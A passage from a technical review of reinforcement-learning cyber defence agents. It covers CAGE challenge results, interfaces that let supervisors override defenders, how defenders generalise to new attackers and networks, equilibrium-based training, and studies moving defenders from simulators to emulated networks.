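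Against the standard attacker, the alert-based supervisor worsened KEEP's average score by 75 points. Penalties for up to 77 extra *Restores* could explain nearly all of that. Rice and colleagues don't report results for this supervisor with idle delivery, so it is unclear how much better it would do if its orders ran.

No people took part in these experiments. A person might notice that the database server is still compromised and repeat the order, or might assume the defender had refused. Either reaction would change the consequences of a discarded order, and the script can't show which is more common.

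The evidence also comes from one simulator. CAGE 4 certainly has the fault, since it is visible in the code and in the counts of orders that ran. CAGE 2 can't have it, because its actions finish in a single step, and Rice and colleagues leave open whether Cyberwheel does. A real response tool might instead reject or queue an order, so its developers would have to test what it does.

### A language model that wouldn't wait

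A busy defender can also receive orders from its own decision-maker. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o3-mini control one of the five CAGE 4 defenders and explain each decision. The other four were versions of KEEP. At each step, o3-mini received the status of its last action, which could be "in progress." But its instructions didn't mention the *Sleep* action, because the researchers wanted to keep the agent active.

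Castro and colleagues sorted 499 explanations from one episode into four groups. In one group of 101, the model typically ordered *Analyse* to check on a decoy that was still being set up. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator discards any such order that arrives before the decoy is ready. The number discarded among the 101 is unknown. The model incurred no penalty for discarded orders, but it was making decisions that could have no effect.

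Castro and colleagues suggest that telling the model about *Sleep* could improve its performance. The model was already told that it was busy, but the instructions gave it no option to wait.

The simulator's record is easy to misread. The same study describes KEEP as a passive defender that relies heavily on *Sleep*, but according to Rice and colleagues, KEEP can't choose *Sleep*. The counts most likely came from the simulator's record, which contains a *Sleep* for every unfinished step of a longer action. KEEP was probably carrying out longer actions during some of the steps that looked passive.

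### What an override interface needs

At a minimum, the defender should acknowledge each order. The supervisor in the example needed to know at step 12 that the *Restore* of the database server had not started. Rice and colleagues recommend that CAGE 4 either return its existing error for an invalid action or stop asking busy agents for a decision. They also want the simulator to deduct reward only for orders it accepts. An interface for people should report when the defender accepts an order and again when it finishes the job, naming the machine each time.

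The supervisor also needs to see what the defender is doing before giving an order. A screen could show that the defender is restoring the mail server and will be free at step 15. Castro and colleagues gave the defenders a simpler version of this, using one of the eight bits in each message to signal that the sender was busy. CAGE 4 already produces a status that would be enough for a similar display if TTCP included it in the documented observation.

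The interface could hold an order while the defender is busy. Rice and colleagues tested a queue that kept the first order the script issued during a busy period and delivered it at the next free step. Against Wrecker, the queue did about as well as idle delivery on KEEP, differing by 1.2 points. On H-MARL Expert, it scored 29.9 points worse than idle delivery but kept about 90 percent of idle delivery's gain over immediate delivery.

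The small loss on H-MARL Expert may come from orders going out of date. A queued order reflects the network as it was a few steps earlier, while idle delivery chooses a target at the last moment. In CAGE 4, an order waits at most four steps for a *Restore* to finish. Resetting a real server could take much longer, so an interface should let the supervisor change or withdraw a waiting order, and perhaps ask for confirmation if the situation has changed.

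A log should contain the supervisor's orders as well as the actions taken. For each order, it should record who gave it and when, what the defender would have done instead, whether the system accepted it, and when the action finished. Without the orders, somebody investigating the breach of the database server couldn't tell whether the supervisor did nothing or gave an order that was lost. CAGE 4's evaluation script doesn't save orders.

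A CAGE 4 supervisor can't stop an action that has already begun. If the defender wrongly starts to reset a payroll server, the supervisor can only choose what the defender does afterward. Stopping a real reset halfway might leave the machine unusable, so a supervisor must be able to veto a reset before it starts.

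## Do defenders cope with attackers and networks they were not trained on?

A supervisor is most likely to need a veto when a defender faces an attacker or network unlike those it trained on. CAGE 1 and CAGE 2 barely tested this situation, because entrants knew the network and the scripted attackers in advance and could design their defenders for them.

### One specialist for each script

The defender that won CAGE 1, described in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Hicks and colleagues, 2022), consists of three learned policies. Two are specialists, one trained only against the B-line attack script and the other only against Meander. The third is a controller that decides at every step which specialist acts. It was trained against an attack script chosen at random for each episode.

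| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| B-line specialist | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Meander specialist | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Controller | −11.01 | −5.84 |
| Always the matching specialist | −10.70 | −6.12 |

The controller did about as well as a version that always knew which attacker it faced. The attackers' scripts are probably easy to tell apart because they move through the network so differently. Each specialist then has only one pattern of attack to learn. But the challenge included no other active attacker, so the score doesn't show how the controller performs when neither specialist fits. The table suggests that choosing the wrong specialist makes the defense much worse.

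King and colleagues tested this on the winner of CAGE 2, which also had a specialist for each script but chose between them with a hand-written rule. They made both scripts skip about half their turns at random. The rule then chose the B-line specialist against the slowed Meander. In the worst case, the defender lost about 21 times as many points as before, even though a slower attacker should be easier to stop.

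King and colleagues had also trained a single policy against both scripts. It lost about half as much to the slow B-line as to the normal one, and its results against Meander stayed about the same or improved slightly.

### Swapping machines in a familiar network

In *Beyond CAGE* (2022), researchers at Apple tested their six CAGE 2 entries on networks and an attacker not used in training. In one network they swapped the identities of four user machines, which changed the machines' operating systems and the order in which the attacker found new hosts. In another they swapped two enterprise servers. In a third they left the machines unchanged but added extra routes for the attacker from the user machines to the servers.

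The new attacker was a variant of Meander that wastes turns on machines it already controls. It did less damage than Meander did against a defender that does nothing.

The table shows the sum of each entry's average scores against B-line and Meander at three episode lengths. The last column compares the new attacker with Meander over 100 steps.

| Entry and its place in CAGE 2 | Original network | User machines swapped | Servers swapped | Extra routes | New attacker |
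|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 policies voting in groups (2nd) | −57.1 | −140.9 | −172.3 | −71.2 | 38% worse |
| 7 policies voting (6th) | −58.6 | −137.2 | −183.6 | −74.1 | 33% worse |
| One policy trained in stages (8th) | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 | 35% worse |
| The same with learned action features (9th) | −72.3 | −166.2 | −172.5 | −103.5 | 11% worse |
| One tuned PPO policy (10th) | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 | 65% worse |
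| Separate policies for action and target (14th) | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 | 27% better |

(Two published totals for the swapped user machines don't match the scores behind them. The paper gives −166.2 for the 37 policies and −147.2 for the seven, but the component scores add up to the figures in the table.)

The swaps did not make the network harder to defend, since a rule that only restores machines and a defender that does nothing both scored within a few percent of their original results. The trained defenders lost points because they had learned facts about particular machines. Each host has a fixed place in the observation, so a defender can learn which decoy works on the second server without learning why. After the swap, that server runs a different operating system and the decoy no longer works there.

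The highest-placed entries' scores also worsened the most in relative terms. Both voting defenders lost about three times as many points when the servers were swapped, and the eighth-placed entry overtook them. The Apple team considers the extra routes a more realistic test, because a company usually knows what its machines run but may not know every path between them. With the extra routes, most entries lost up to about a quarter more points, and the worst affected lost 43 percent more.

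The new attacker raised the losses of five entries by only about 3 to 15 points over 100 steps, and all five still did far better than the untrained baselines. The increase matters, though, because a generally weaker attacker can be harder for a defender that trained against a different one. MiniCAGE defenders had a similar problem when the turn order changed.

### Defenders that don't depend on a fixed list of machines

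KEEP avoids the problem with swapped machines by applying the same weights to every host. When King and colleagues shuffled the position of every host in CAGE 2, KEEP's score changed by less than 2 percent.

They also tested a version that joins information about all the hosts into one fixed-length list. On the original network, this version did slightly better than KEEP's design, with a total of −57.30 against −60.14. After the shuffle, it fell to −1,950.72, about the same as choosing actions at random. The same version had coped well with the slowed attackers, so success against a new attacker is poor evidence that a defender can handle a new network.

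Shared weights also let a defender run on networks of different sizes, whereas Kitware's policy shaping relied on training a new defender for each size. Adding or removing one machine in CAGE 2 had little effect on how well KEEP's design performed, but the design struggled with eight more user machines.

King and colleagues found a similar limit in Yawning Titan. They trained a defender on one random 40-machine network and tested it on 50 new ones of the same size. It scored 0.996, compared with 0.17 for a standard defender, where 1 means the attacker never compromised a machine. Its score stayed near 1 on networks of up to 50 machines, then declined as the networks grew.

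Defenders trained and tested on smaller networks did worse, scoring 0.82 with 10 machines and 0.56 with 20. King and colleagues suggest that the 40-machine network gave the defender more varied experience. A good result at one network size is weak evidence of how well defenders will do at other sizes.

### TERLA's five actions

Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, keep the number of actions fixed as well. Their system, TERLA, uses a graph network to turn the defender's view of any network into 70 numbers. The policy then chooses among five actions:

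- do nothing
- check the least compromised host for malware
- remove malicious access from the most compromised host
- reset the most compromised host
- place a decoy on the most compromised host

A hand-written rule finds the target. It ranks hosts with alerts for both a malicious process and a malicious connection as most compromised, followed by those with only a process alert, then those with only a connection alert.

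If one machine has a connection alert, another has both kinds of alert, and the policy chooses a reset, the rule picks the machine with both. TERLA needs five outputs whether the network has 16 hosts or 48. An ordinary PPO policy would need a separate output for each of four actions on each host, or 64 outputs for 16 hosts and 192 for 48.

The rule cannot rank machines by importance. If a payroll server and a lobby screen have the same alerts, it picks whichever comes first in the list. Dudman and Bull point out that CAGE 4's observations contain nothing that would support a better choice.

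They evaluated TERLA in CAGE 4 over 100 episodes of 500 steps.

| Defenders | Average score |
|---|---|
| No defense | −6,650 |
| PPO with TERLA's training changes | −6,300 |
| Random actions | −5,150 |
| Ordinary PPO | −2,825 |
| Five separate TERLA policies | −2,773 |
| One TERLA policy used by all five defenders | −2,048 |

The training changes gave each defender a simpler reward and paused its decisions while it was busy. These changes alone did not help PPO, so TERLA's results depend on its graph network, its action set or both.

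The separate TERLA policies did no better than ordinary PPO. Scores varied by about 900 points between episodes, which gives each average a standard error of about 90, so the 52-point gap could easily be due to chance. The shared policy's 777-point lead is much too large to be explained by variation between episodes, although another training run might give a different result.

The shared policy trained on every part of the network it later defended, including the small zones and the larger headquarters. Its score is good evidence that one policy can handle several sizes, but Dudman and Bull didn't test it on sizes outside that range. TERLA also acted in only 6 to 7 percent of steps, while ordinary PPO acted in about a third. That difference would matter on a network where any action could interrupt someone's work.

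KEEP's published score of −193.68 is about ten times better than the shared TERLA policy's. Part of the gap may be because TERLA leaves out the actions that block and allow traffic, which four of KEEP's five defenders mainly relied on.

### Training on more networks

Another option is to vary the training. Miles, Farmer and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, report that projects in their British program had typically trained defenders on no more than five networks or attackers, and that the defenders overfitted as a result. One project therefore had GPT-4 write 80 synthetic networks, which security specialists checked for realism, and set aside 20 for testing. Defenders trained on 20 networks did better on the test networks than defenders trained on five or one, although the paper describes the analysis as rudimentary.

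A different project in the program gave PPO policies beliefs from adaptive social learning, a method in which agents share and update their estimates of what is happening. After training on a nine-node network, the defenders won 93.5 percent of games on a different nine-node network, compared with 94.4 percent for defenders trained there. On a 50-node network they won 88.4 percent. The researchers call these results early and want to confirm them.

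### When the attacker changes

Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, describe CAGE 2 defenders that combine learned policies with a behavior tree, a hand-designed hierarchy of checks and actions. At every step the program starts at the top of the tree, and the result of each check determines which branch runs next. One branch selects a strategy to match the attacker. Other checks test for situations outside the training data, where the defender can fall back on restoring a machine.

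Researchers have tested these defenders against an attacker that switches from the Meander script to B-line after a random number of steps. This is harder than CAGE 2, where the attacker follows one script for the whole episode. But the defenders have seen both scripts in training, so a good selector between trained policies is enough to handle the switch.

In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) went further by giving the attacker two new abilities. They trained an attacker against KEEP, using a behavior tree to reward the attacker for making progress. They then retrained KEEP against a mixture of the learned attacker, B-line and Meander.

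| Attacker's abilities | Learned attacker, before retraining | Learned attacker, after | B-line, after | Meander, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −42.1 | −35.9 | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| With ability 1 | −392.4 | −21.3 | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| With ability 2 | −757.5 | −55.2 | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| With both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −21.2 | −18.8 |

Retraining prevented most of the damage. Before retraining, KEEP averaged −14.9 against B-line and −16.8 against Meander. Retraining lowered its scores against these old attackers by between 2 and 10 points per episode, which Potteiger and colleagues call marginal. The defender's losses to B-line rose by between 19 and 67 percent, but retraining is still worthwhile if the new abilities are a real threat.

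However, the retrained KEEP was tested against the same learned attackers it had just trained with. The paper doesn't report training a new attacker against the retrained KEEP, which may therefore have new weaknesses. The method also needs an expert to design the tree by hand.

### Training by repeated best responses

The obvious next step is to keep going, training a new attacker against the new defender and then a new defender against that attacker. A defender that trains only against the latest attacker might forget how to stop earlier ones, so researchers keep the old policies on both sides. The method is called double oracle, or policy-space response oracles in its more general form. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, describe a loop with three steps:

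1. Play every defender against every attacker and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Find an equilibrium of the table, meaning a mixture of defenders and a mixture of attackers from which neither side gains by switching.
3. Train a new defender against the attackers' mixture and a new attacker against the defenders' mixture, then add both to the table.

The loop stops when neither new policy improves on its side's mixture.

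Exploitability is how much more an attacker would gain by switching from its current strategy to its best response to the current defender. For example, suppose a CAGE 1 defender always uses the Meander specialist, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. An attacker currently using Meander gains 7.06 points but could gain 38.52 by switching to B-line, so the exploitability is 38.52 − 7.06 = 31.46.

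Now suppose the defender picks a specialist at random before each episode, choosing the B-line specialist with probability p. Its expected losses are

against B-line: 10.80p + 38.52(1 − p)

against Meander: 61.05p + 7.06(1 − p)

These are equal at p ≈ 0.385, where the defender loses about 27.8 points to either script. The attacker can't gain by switching scripts, so exploitability within this table is zero. But the defender still loses far more than the CAGE 1 controller, which reacts to what it observes. Low exploitability means only that adapting doesn't help the attacker, so the defender may still be poor. The loop can find something better than a mixture of the old policies by training new ones in the third step.

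*An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to learned defenders. It extended the approach so that several training methods can each propose a new policy, and used potential-based reward shaping to speed up training. Miles, in *AI vs. AI*, reports the results for the British program. The final defender is a group of policies weighted according to the equilibrium. On CAGE 2, exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50. In PrimAITE, where a genetic algorithm searched for attackers, it fell from 0.01938 to 0.0036.

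### What the search can guarantee

True exploitability can't be negative, because an attacker can always keep its current strategy and gain zero. The −12.50 means that the newly trained attacker did 12.5 points worse than the existing ones. That is encouraging, since the same kind of search had found a large weakness before. But the search failed to find strategies as good as those already in the table, so it could have missed better ones too.

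The loop is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of the whole game if the best responses are exact. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) explains that computing an exact best response is intractable in a large cyber simulator, so researchers use reinforcement learning to approximate one. An attacker found this way shows the minimum size of the defender's weakness, but failing to find one doesn't rule out a large weakness.

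Potteiger and colleagues' results show that a vulnerable defender can look nearly safe when it is tested only against attackers trained on the standard CAGE 2 reward. They also trained attackers against the CAGE 2 winner in the original game, without any new abilities. B-line and Meander never disrupted the operational server. An attacker trained on the standard reward disrupted it in 3 percent of steps, and one trained with the behavior tree did so in 66 percent.

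The payoffs in the table are estimates too. If each is within 3 points of the true value, neither side can gain more than 6 points by switching from an equilibrium of the estimated table to another policy in the table. Lanier and colleagues tightened this standard bound by weighting each error by how often the opponent's mixture uses the policy involved. In their three test games, the new bounds were four to six times tighter.

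This also lets them save simulation time. Twenty policies on each side make 400 pairings, each of which takes many runs. Their method simulates the pairings most likely to affect the equilibrium and predicts the results of the rest. On two cyber-defense simulators, it found the least exploitable equilibria when the simulation budget was smallest. But the bounds cover only policies already in the table, so they can't rule out a stronger attacker that nobody has trained or written, such as the disruption-focused one in CAGE 4.

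Even an exact search would cover only the actions the simulator gives the attacker. While KEEP was defending, the behavior-tree attacker never disrupted the operational server with its original actions, but it did so in 63 percent of steps when given both new abilities.

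## What happens when a defender leaves the simulator?

A defender trained in a simulator often performs worse on a real network because of the sim-to-real gap. The simulator's designers choose what the attacker can do, what an alert means and how long a reset takes, but they control none of these on a real network.

How much a test proves depends on where the defender runs. An emulated network runs real operating systems and software on virtual machines, usually with scripted users and attackers. A physical testbed also includes real equipment, such as a robot or a ship's controls. None of the tests in this section took place on a production network, which, unlike the other two, people rely on to get work done.

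### Where the gap comes from

After their November 2025 workshop, Hicks and colleagues divided the gap into two parts. The *virtualization gap* is the difference between simulated machines, users and attackers and real ones. It would disappear if a defender could train on a production network with real users and intruders. The *modeling gap* comes from how designers turn a network into a learning task. They choose what the defender observes, what it can do, how game steps relate to clock time, and what it is rewarded for. A defender trained on a perfect copy of a company's network could still fail because of those choices.

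*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) moved defenders from a simulator to an emulated network and listed what went wrong. At first, the defender could delete user accounts that the attacker had taken over, but the attacker mostly took the root account, and deleting it broke the machine. The simulated users could turn machines on, as real staff can, so they restarted computers that the defender had shut down. In the simulator, a defender could block the attacker completely, but on the emulated network a mistake left the attacker's first machine without monitoring software, so the defender could not act on that machine.

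Some simulators show the defender directly whether a host is compromised. Hicks and colleagues call this a "magic" observation, because real sensors report suspicious events but can't reliably confirm a compromise. A defender that depends on this observation won't have the information it needs outside the simulator.

Actions can have side effects that the simulator leaves out. The first version of Nyberg and colleagues' command for isolating a machine also blocked the machine's alerts to the monitoring system. The defender could no longer see what was happening on the machine, and the lack of alerts could easily be mistaken for a successful cleanup.

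Simulators often treat every action as equally long, which causes problems when a defender leaves the simulator. On Du and Kiekintveld's emulated network, isolating a machine takes less than a second and rebooting one takes two to six seconds, while the defender acts every five seconds. A defender trained in a simulator where both actions finish within one step might find the machine still down and reboot it again. Step length also changes how heavily the defender discounts later penalties. At γ = 0.99, a penalty eight minutes away counts 38 percent as much as an immediate one if steps last five seconds (0.99^96), but 85 percent as much if they last 30 seconds (0.99^16).

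The reward can also stop matching what happens on the network. Nyberg and colleagues penalized the defender for an outage from the moment it sent a command. Some commands never ran because the monitoring system's queue was full, so the defender could lose points for shutting down a machine that was still running, possibly with the attacker on it.

### From an alert to a command

Nyberg and colleagues ran their tests on Crate, a cyber range that the Swedish Defence Research Agency uses for military and civilian exercises. Their network has 37 virtual machines in four subnets and models an organization that tracks maintenance, orders spare parts and pays salaries. Simulated staff exchange emails, open files and use remote desktops, and a simulated administrator occasionally logs in to run commands. The team found earlier tests on running machines, but all of them used fewer than ten hosts.

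The defender's control loop runs every 30 seconds:

1. Wazuh, a security monitoring tool, collects events from the machines and raises an alert when one matches its rules.
2. A translation program matches the alert to one of 11 kinds of attack step, such as an attempt to exploit a vulnerability on the file server.
3. The program adds the attack step to a database of machines, their connections, their importance and earlier attack steps.
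4. The policy, a graph neural network, reads the database and gives each possible action a probability. The system takes the most probable one.
5. The program turns that choice into a command, and Wazuh carries it out.

The defender has only two commands. One powers off a machine, and the other adds a firewall rule that cuts the machine off from other subnets. The defender has no command to reverse either.

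Like KEEP, the policy can handle a changing number of machines. Removing minor machines from the network in some episodes had no significant effect on any defender's results.

The team trained the policy for two million steps in the simulator described in *The MAL Simulator* (2026), varying the network layout and the attacker's strategy and starting point. They built the simulated network from an inventory of the emulated one, so the layouts match well. But the simulator shows the defender the attack steps directly, whereas on the emulated network they have to be inferred from alerts.

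The team wrote the translation rules by hand after running the attacker and the users for a week. They tried to miss as few attack steps as possible, so the rules treat most alerts as attack steps, whatever caused them. To measure false alarms, the team ran the network with no attacker. On average, each attack step had a 1.7 percent chance of being falsely reported in each 30-second time step when no users were active, and a 3.3 percent chance when users were active.

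### What it cost to defend the network

In each two-hour episode, an automated attack tool called Lore tried to break into the network. In one setup, it took the fastest route to the payroll server. In the other, it moved through the network more randomly and compromised more machines.

The team tested two defenders, one trained on perfect observations and the other on observations in which each attack step had a 1 percent chance of appearing falsely and a 1 percent chance of going unreported. It compared them with a defender that does nothing and a hand-written rule that responds to every reported attack step. Five people with experience in log analysis also played one episode each, using Wazuh's dashboard and the same two commands.

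The people who designed the organization's network rated each machine's confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) from 1 to 5. The cost of a step is the sum of

C + I for each compromised machine

A for each machine the defender has powered off

A / 2 for each machine the defender has isolated

A staff computer has ratings of 2, 5 and 5, so the defender loses 7 points a step when it is compromised, 5 when it is off and 2.5 when it is isolated. An episode has 240 steps, so a defender that isolates a healthy staff computer at the start loses 2.5 × 240 = 600 points.

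The table shows average costs from 134 automated episodes and the five people's sessions. Lower costs are better. The defense cost is the part of the total that comes from the defender's own actions.

| Defender | Wandering attacker: total | Wandering attacker: defense cost | Direct attacker: total | Direct attacker: defense cost | Direct attacker, no users: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 2,883 | 0 | 2,904 |
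| Hand-written rule | 12,157 | 10,107 | 9,525 | 8,046 | 4,721 |
| Trained without noise | 14,270 | 12,456 | 13,205 | 11,770 | 6,307 |
| Trained with noise | 8,597 | 5,565 | 5,812 | 4,157 | 3,214 |
| People | 2,875 | 1,069 | 2,956 | 815 | (not tested) |

The defender trained with noise beat the hand-written rule against both attackers, with and without users, while the one trained on perfect observations lost to the rule every time. Adding 1 percent noise to the training cut the total cost by 37 to 56 percent, depending on the conditions. The study compares only one defender of each kind, so luck in training could explain some of the difference, but the defender trained with noise did better in every condition.

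Against the direct attacker, however, doing nothing scored better than any automated defender. It also scored slightly better than the average of the three people who faced that attacker, although one of them did better. The attacker took few valuable machines on its way to the payroll server, so a defender could easily do more harm than the attacker did.

This result depends on the prices. Suppose the organization multiplied the cost of compromised machines by k. With users present, the defender trained with noise would break even with doing nothing when

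2,883k = 1,655k + 4,157, or k ≈ 3.4

Without users, the same calculation gives k ≈ 1.25. Against the wandering attacker, the defender would still be worth using if compromises cost almost 30 percent less.

The do-nothing baseline also exposed a fault in the experiment. For several rounds, Lore malfunctioned, and the team thought the defenders were blocking it. They noticed the problem only when doing nothing scored as well as the defenders. From then on, they began each day by running the attacker alone to check that it worked.

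### Why false alarms did so much damage

The users never attacked anything, but their activity raised the noise-trained defender's total cost against the direct attacker by about 80 percent. Its attack cost hardly changed (1,673 without users and 1,655 with them), while its defense cost rose from 1,541 to 4,157. The whole increase came from machines the defender isolated or shut down. For the rule and the other trained defender, the attack cost rose as well, perhaps because they were responding to false alarms while Lore continued its attack.

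The defender faced far more false alarms than it had been trained for. Over 240 steps, an attack step would falsely appear about 2.4 times at the training rate of 1 percent, and about eight times at the measured rate of 3.3 percent. The defender can't bring a machine back, so each mistake keeps reducing its score until the episode ends.

The problem would probably be worse on a production network. Every scored episode contained an attack, so an aggressive defender always had something to gain. Most two-hour periods at a real company contain no intrusion, but the backups and administrators' logins that cause false alarms would continue. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that their approach is still far from practical for a real organization, mainly because it is very sensitive to false alerts.

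People handled the false alarms much better. Their average defense costs were lower than the cost of isolating two staff computers for a whole episode. They may have better judgment, but they also had more information. A person can read on the dashboard which account logged in and what it did, while the policy receives only the attack step that the translation program assigned to the alert. Improving the translation program might therefore help as much as training the policy better.

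### Training on the network itself

Du and Kiekintveld train FOE-Dreamer on the kind of network it will defend, so it doesn't have to move from a simulator. Their emulated network has two public websites, a time server, a database, an internal web server and three workstations. Attackers use a real exploit against a known flaw in a WordPress plugin, and also take advantage of weak passwords and badly configured software. The GHOSTS program generates web browsing, remote logins, database queries and file transfers. When the defender isolates a machine, its users really lose their connections.

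The defender can isolate or reboot a machine, increase its logging, set a trap or do nothing. It faces two scripted attackers. The Avoidant attacker leaves a machine at the first sign of a trap, and the Enticed attacker continues if the target looks valuable.

Training alternates between real episodes, one on each of eight copies of the network, and practice episodes from the learned model. The system updates the model after each round. Three days of eight-minute episodes on eight copies would give at most 4,320 real episodes, or 432,000 steps. That is about a sixth of the number of steps Bates and colleagues used to train each CAGE 2 defender.

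The model divides its picture of the network into parts. The first, z, covers what the defender can influence, and the second, u, covers background user activity. In simplified form, the model predicts them as

next z from the current z and u, and the defender's action

next u from the current u alone

A third part summarizes the attacker's recent behavior. If alerts jump just as the defender isolates a machine and a backup starts, a model with a single state might attribute the jump to the isolation, while a model with a separate u can attribute it to the backup. Du and Kiekintveld acknowledge that the division is imperfect, because isolating a machine also ends its users' sessions.

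The table shows the average points lost per episode after three days of training, over five training runs for each learned method. Rainbow and IQN are standard algorithms that learn only from real steps.

| Defender | Avoidant attacker | Enticed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |
| Without separate user activity | 62 | 48 |
| Also without the attacker model | 78 | 58 |
| Rainbow | 102 | 76 |
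| IQN | 118 | 84 |
| Hand-written rule | 138 | 88 |
| Random actions | 152 | 242 |
| Does nothing | 178 | 285 |

FOE-Dreamer lost about half as many points as Rainbow. The simplest version, which trains on a learned model but has neither the separate user activity nor the attacker model, achieved nearly half of that improvement. The two additions contributed roughly equal shares of the rest.

During training, the system also learned its attacker model from the attacker's true actions, which Rainbow and IQN could not use. The finished defender doesn't need these actions, but a company training on its own network would have to get them, perhaps by hiring people to stage attacks. The simplest version of the system beat Rainbow without that information, so the main advantage doesn't depend on it.

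These results are strong evidence that a defender can learn from a few days of slow, noisy experience, but they don't show that its skills transfer, because FOE-Dreamer was tested on the same network and against the same two attackers used in training. When it had not identified which attacker it faced, it also sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting machines, which disrupted users for no benefit. Moving it to a production network remains future work.

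### An attacker that transferred perfectly

An older experiment with an attacking agent shows how well a transfer can go when the simulator is built from the target. Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, describe CyGIL, a Canadian defense research system that generates a simulator from the logs of an emulated network. It estimates the chance that action a, taken after observation o, leads to observation o′ by counting:

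P(o′ | o, a) = times a led from o to o′ / times the agent tried a after o

For example, if the attacker guessed passwords 20 times in the same situation and got in five times, guessing passwords there works 25 percent of the time in the simulator.

The attacker started on a machine compromised by phishing and had to reach the server that manages accounts for the whole network. Learning to do this on the emulated network took 7 to 20 days. In a simulator built from enough logs, it took an average of 6 to 26 minutes, depending on the algorithm.

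The main difficulty was collecting the right logs. Ten days of random play didn't produce a good enough simulator, because random play rarely reaches the later stages of an attack. Li and colleagues therefore trained on the emulated network for about 36 hours, built a simulator, trained in it for half an hour, and returned to the emulated network for about an hour to collect better data. An attacker trained for four minutes in the next simulator played optimally in all 50 test runs on the emulated network.

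The attacker transferred completely, but to the same network the logs had come from. The method is also easier to apply to attackers than to defenders. When the simulator had no record of what an action would do, it used the most likely result, which for an attacker is usually that nothing changes. Li and colleagues point out that this isn't normally true for a defender. A defender's observations can change no matter what it does, because attackers and users remain active.

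### Attackers that changed simulators

In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained attackers in Cyberwheel and ran them without retraining in two other simulators, which describe networks differently and offer different actions.

The first method used a hand-built translator that describes each host by how far an attack on it has progressed and turns the policy's choice into "advance the attack on this host." Each simulator then carries out that instruction with its own commands. The second method used an encoder, a small neural network trained to change the observations until another network can't identify which simulator they came from. Training the encoder requires only observations from random play in both simulators.

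The table shows how often the attackers won in Cyberwheel and in NetSecGame, a fairly similar simulator.

| Method | Wins in Cyberwheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | (not reported) | 0.2% |
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Translator | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translator and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

Saika and colleagues emphasize that the encoder cut the difference in the attacker's performance between the two simulators from 51.7 to 15.3 percentage points. But the difference shrank because the attacker did worse in Cyberwheel, and it did no better in NetSecGame. Someone choosing an attacker for NetSecGame would have no reason to prefer one with the encoder.

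The encoder helped far more in CyberBattleSim, which differs more from Cyberwheel. The attacker, which had to take over eight machines, succeeded in all 20 episodes with the encoder. Without the encoder, it did almost nothing and never succeeded. A small difference between wins in the training simulator and wins in the target simulator is therefore a poor measure of a transfer method by itself, and the number of wins in the target matters more.

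The evidence from emulated machines is much more limited. Saika and colleagues compared the mix of action types that the transferred attackers used with that of an attacker on the emulator. The mixes were similar, but two attackers can use the same proportions of scans and exploits on different machines and in a different order. The researchers don't report how often the transferred attackers won on the emulator.

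### A defender on a ship's control system

British researchers have moved a learned defender from a simulator to a closer copy of military equipment. The simulator models the system that controls a ship's propulsion, power and steering. The agent in *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (2024) receives alerts about infected components of the propulsion and chilled water systems. For each component, it can contain the infection, remove it, restore the component or wait.

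*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (Wilson, Menzies and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier version with several cooperating defenders and less reliable alerts. The defenders still won more than 97.5 percent of episodes when alerts worked only 75 percent of the time, which is good evidence that they could cope with missed alerts in the simulator. False alarms are a different problem, and they caused most of the damage on the Swedish range. A defender that misses one alert may get another as the infection spreads, but a false alarm can lead it to shut down a working pump.

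The team then deployed defenders at Porton Down, a British defense laboratory, on a stand-in for a Royal Navy control system. According to the *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) from Frazer-Nash, the engineering company that led the research, government scientists wrote software that sits between the defender and the equipment to reduce the sim-to-real gap. Frazer-Nash calls the deployment a significant engineering challenge and believes it was a world first for military industrial control systems.

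Neither the newsletter nor the company's later announcement, *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025), gives success rates or false-alarm counts. The demonstration is therefore evidence that engineers can connect a learned defender to a realistic ship control system, but it doesn't show how well the defender protects that system. VIRA's trial on a physical testbed at least showed which actions the defender took at each stage of an attack.

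The same research program also moved defenders from the PrimAITE simulator to an emulated network called Imaginary Yak and to the more realistic PalisAIDE, which the next section covers.

### Why the results differ

Agents generally performed better after leaving the simulator when it closely matched the target. CyGIL's attacker trained on a statistical record of the target network and lost no performance when it moved there. The attackers that moved from Cyberwheel to NetSecGame had trained on a different network with different rules, and won less than half their games. Du and Kiekintveld also cite the original CybORG report, in which policies trained in simulation succeeded only 66 percent of the time in the matching emulator.

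The Swedish study suggests that a simulator most needs to match the target in the alerts the defender has to act on. The simulator's layout came from the target's own inventory, and removing a few machines made little difference, but its alerts matched the target's poorly.

Defenders also work with noisier information than attackers. An attacker can usually tell whether its command worked because it either gets access to a machine or doesn't, while a defender has to infer what someone else is doing from alerts that ordinary users also trigger. The perfect transfer of CyGIL's attackers is therefore weak evidence that a defender would transfer as well, even with a simulator built the same way.

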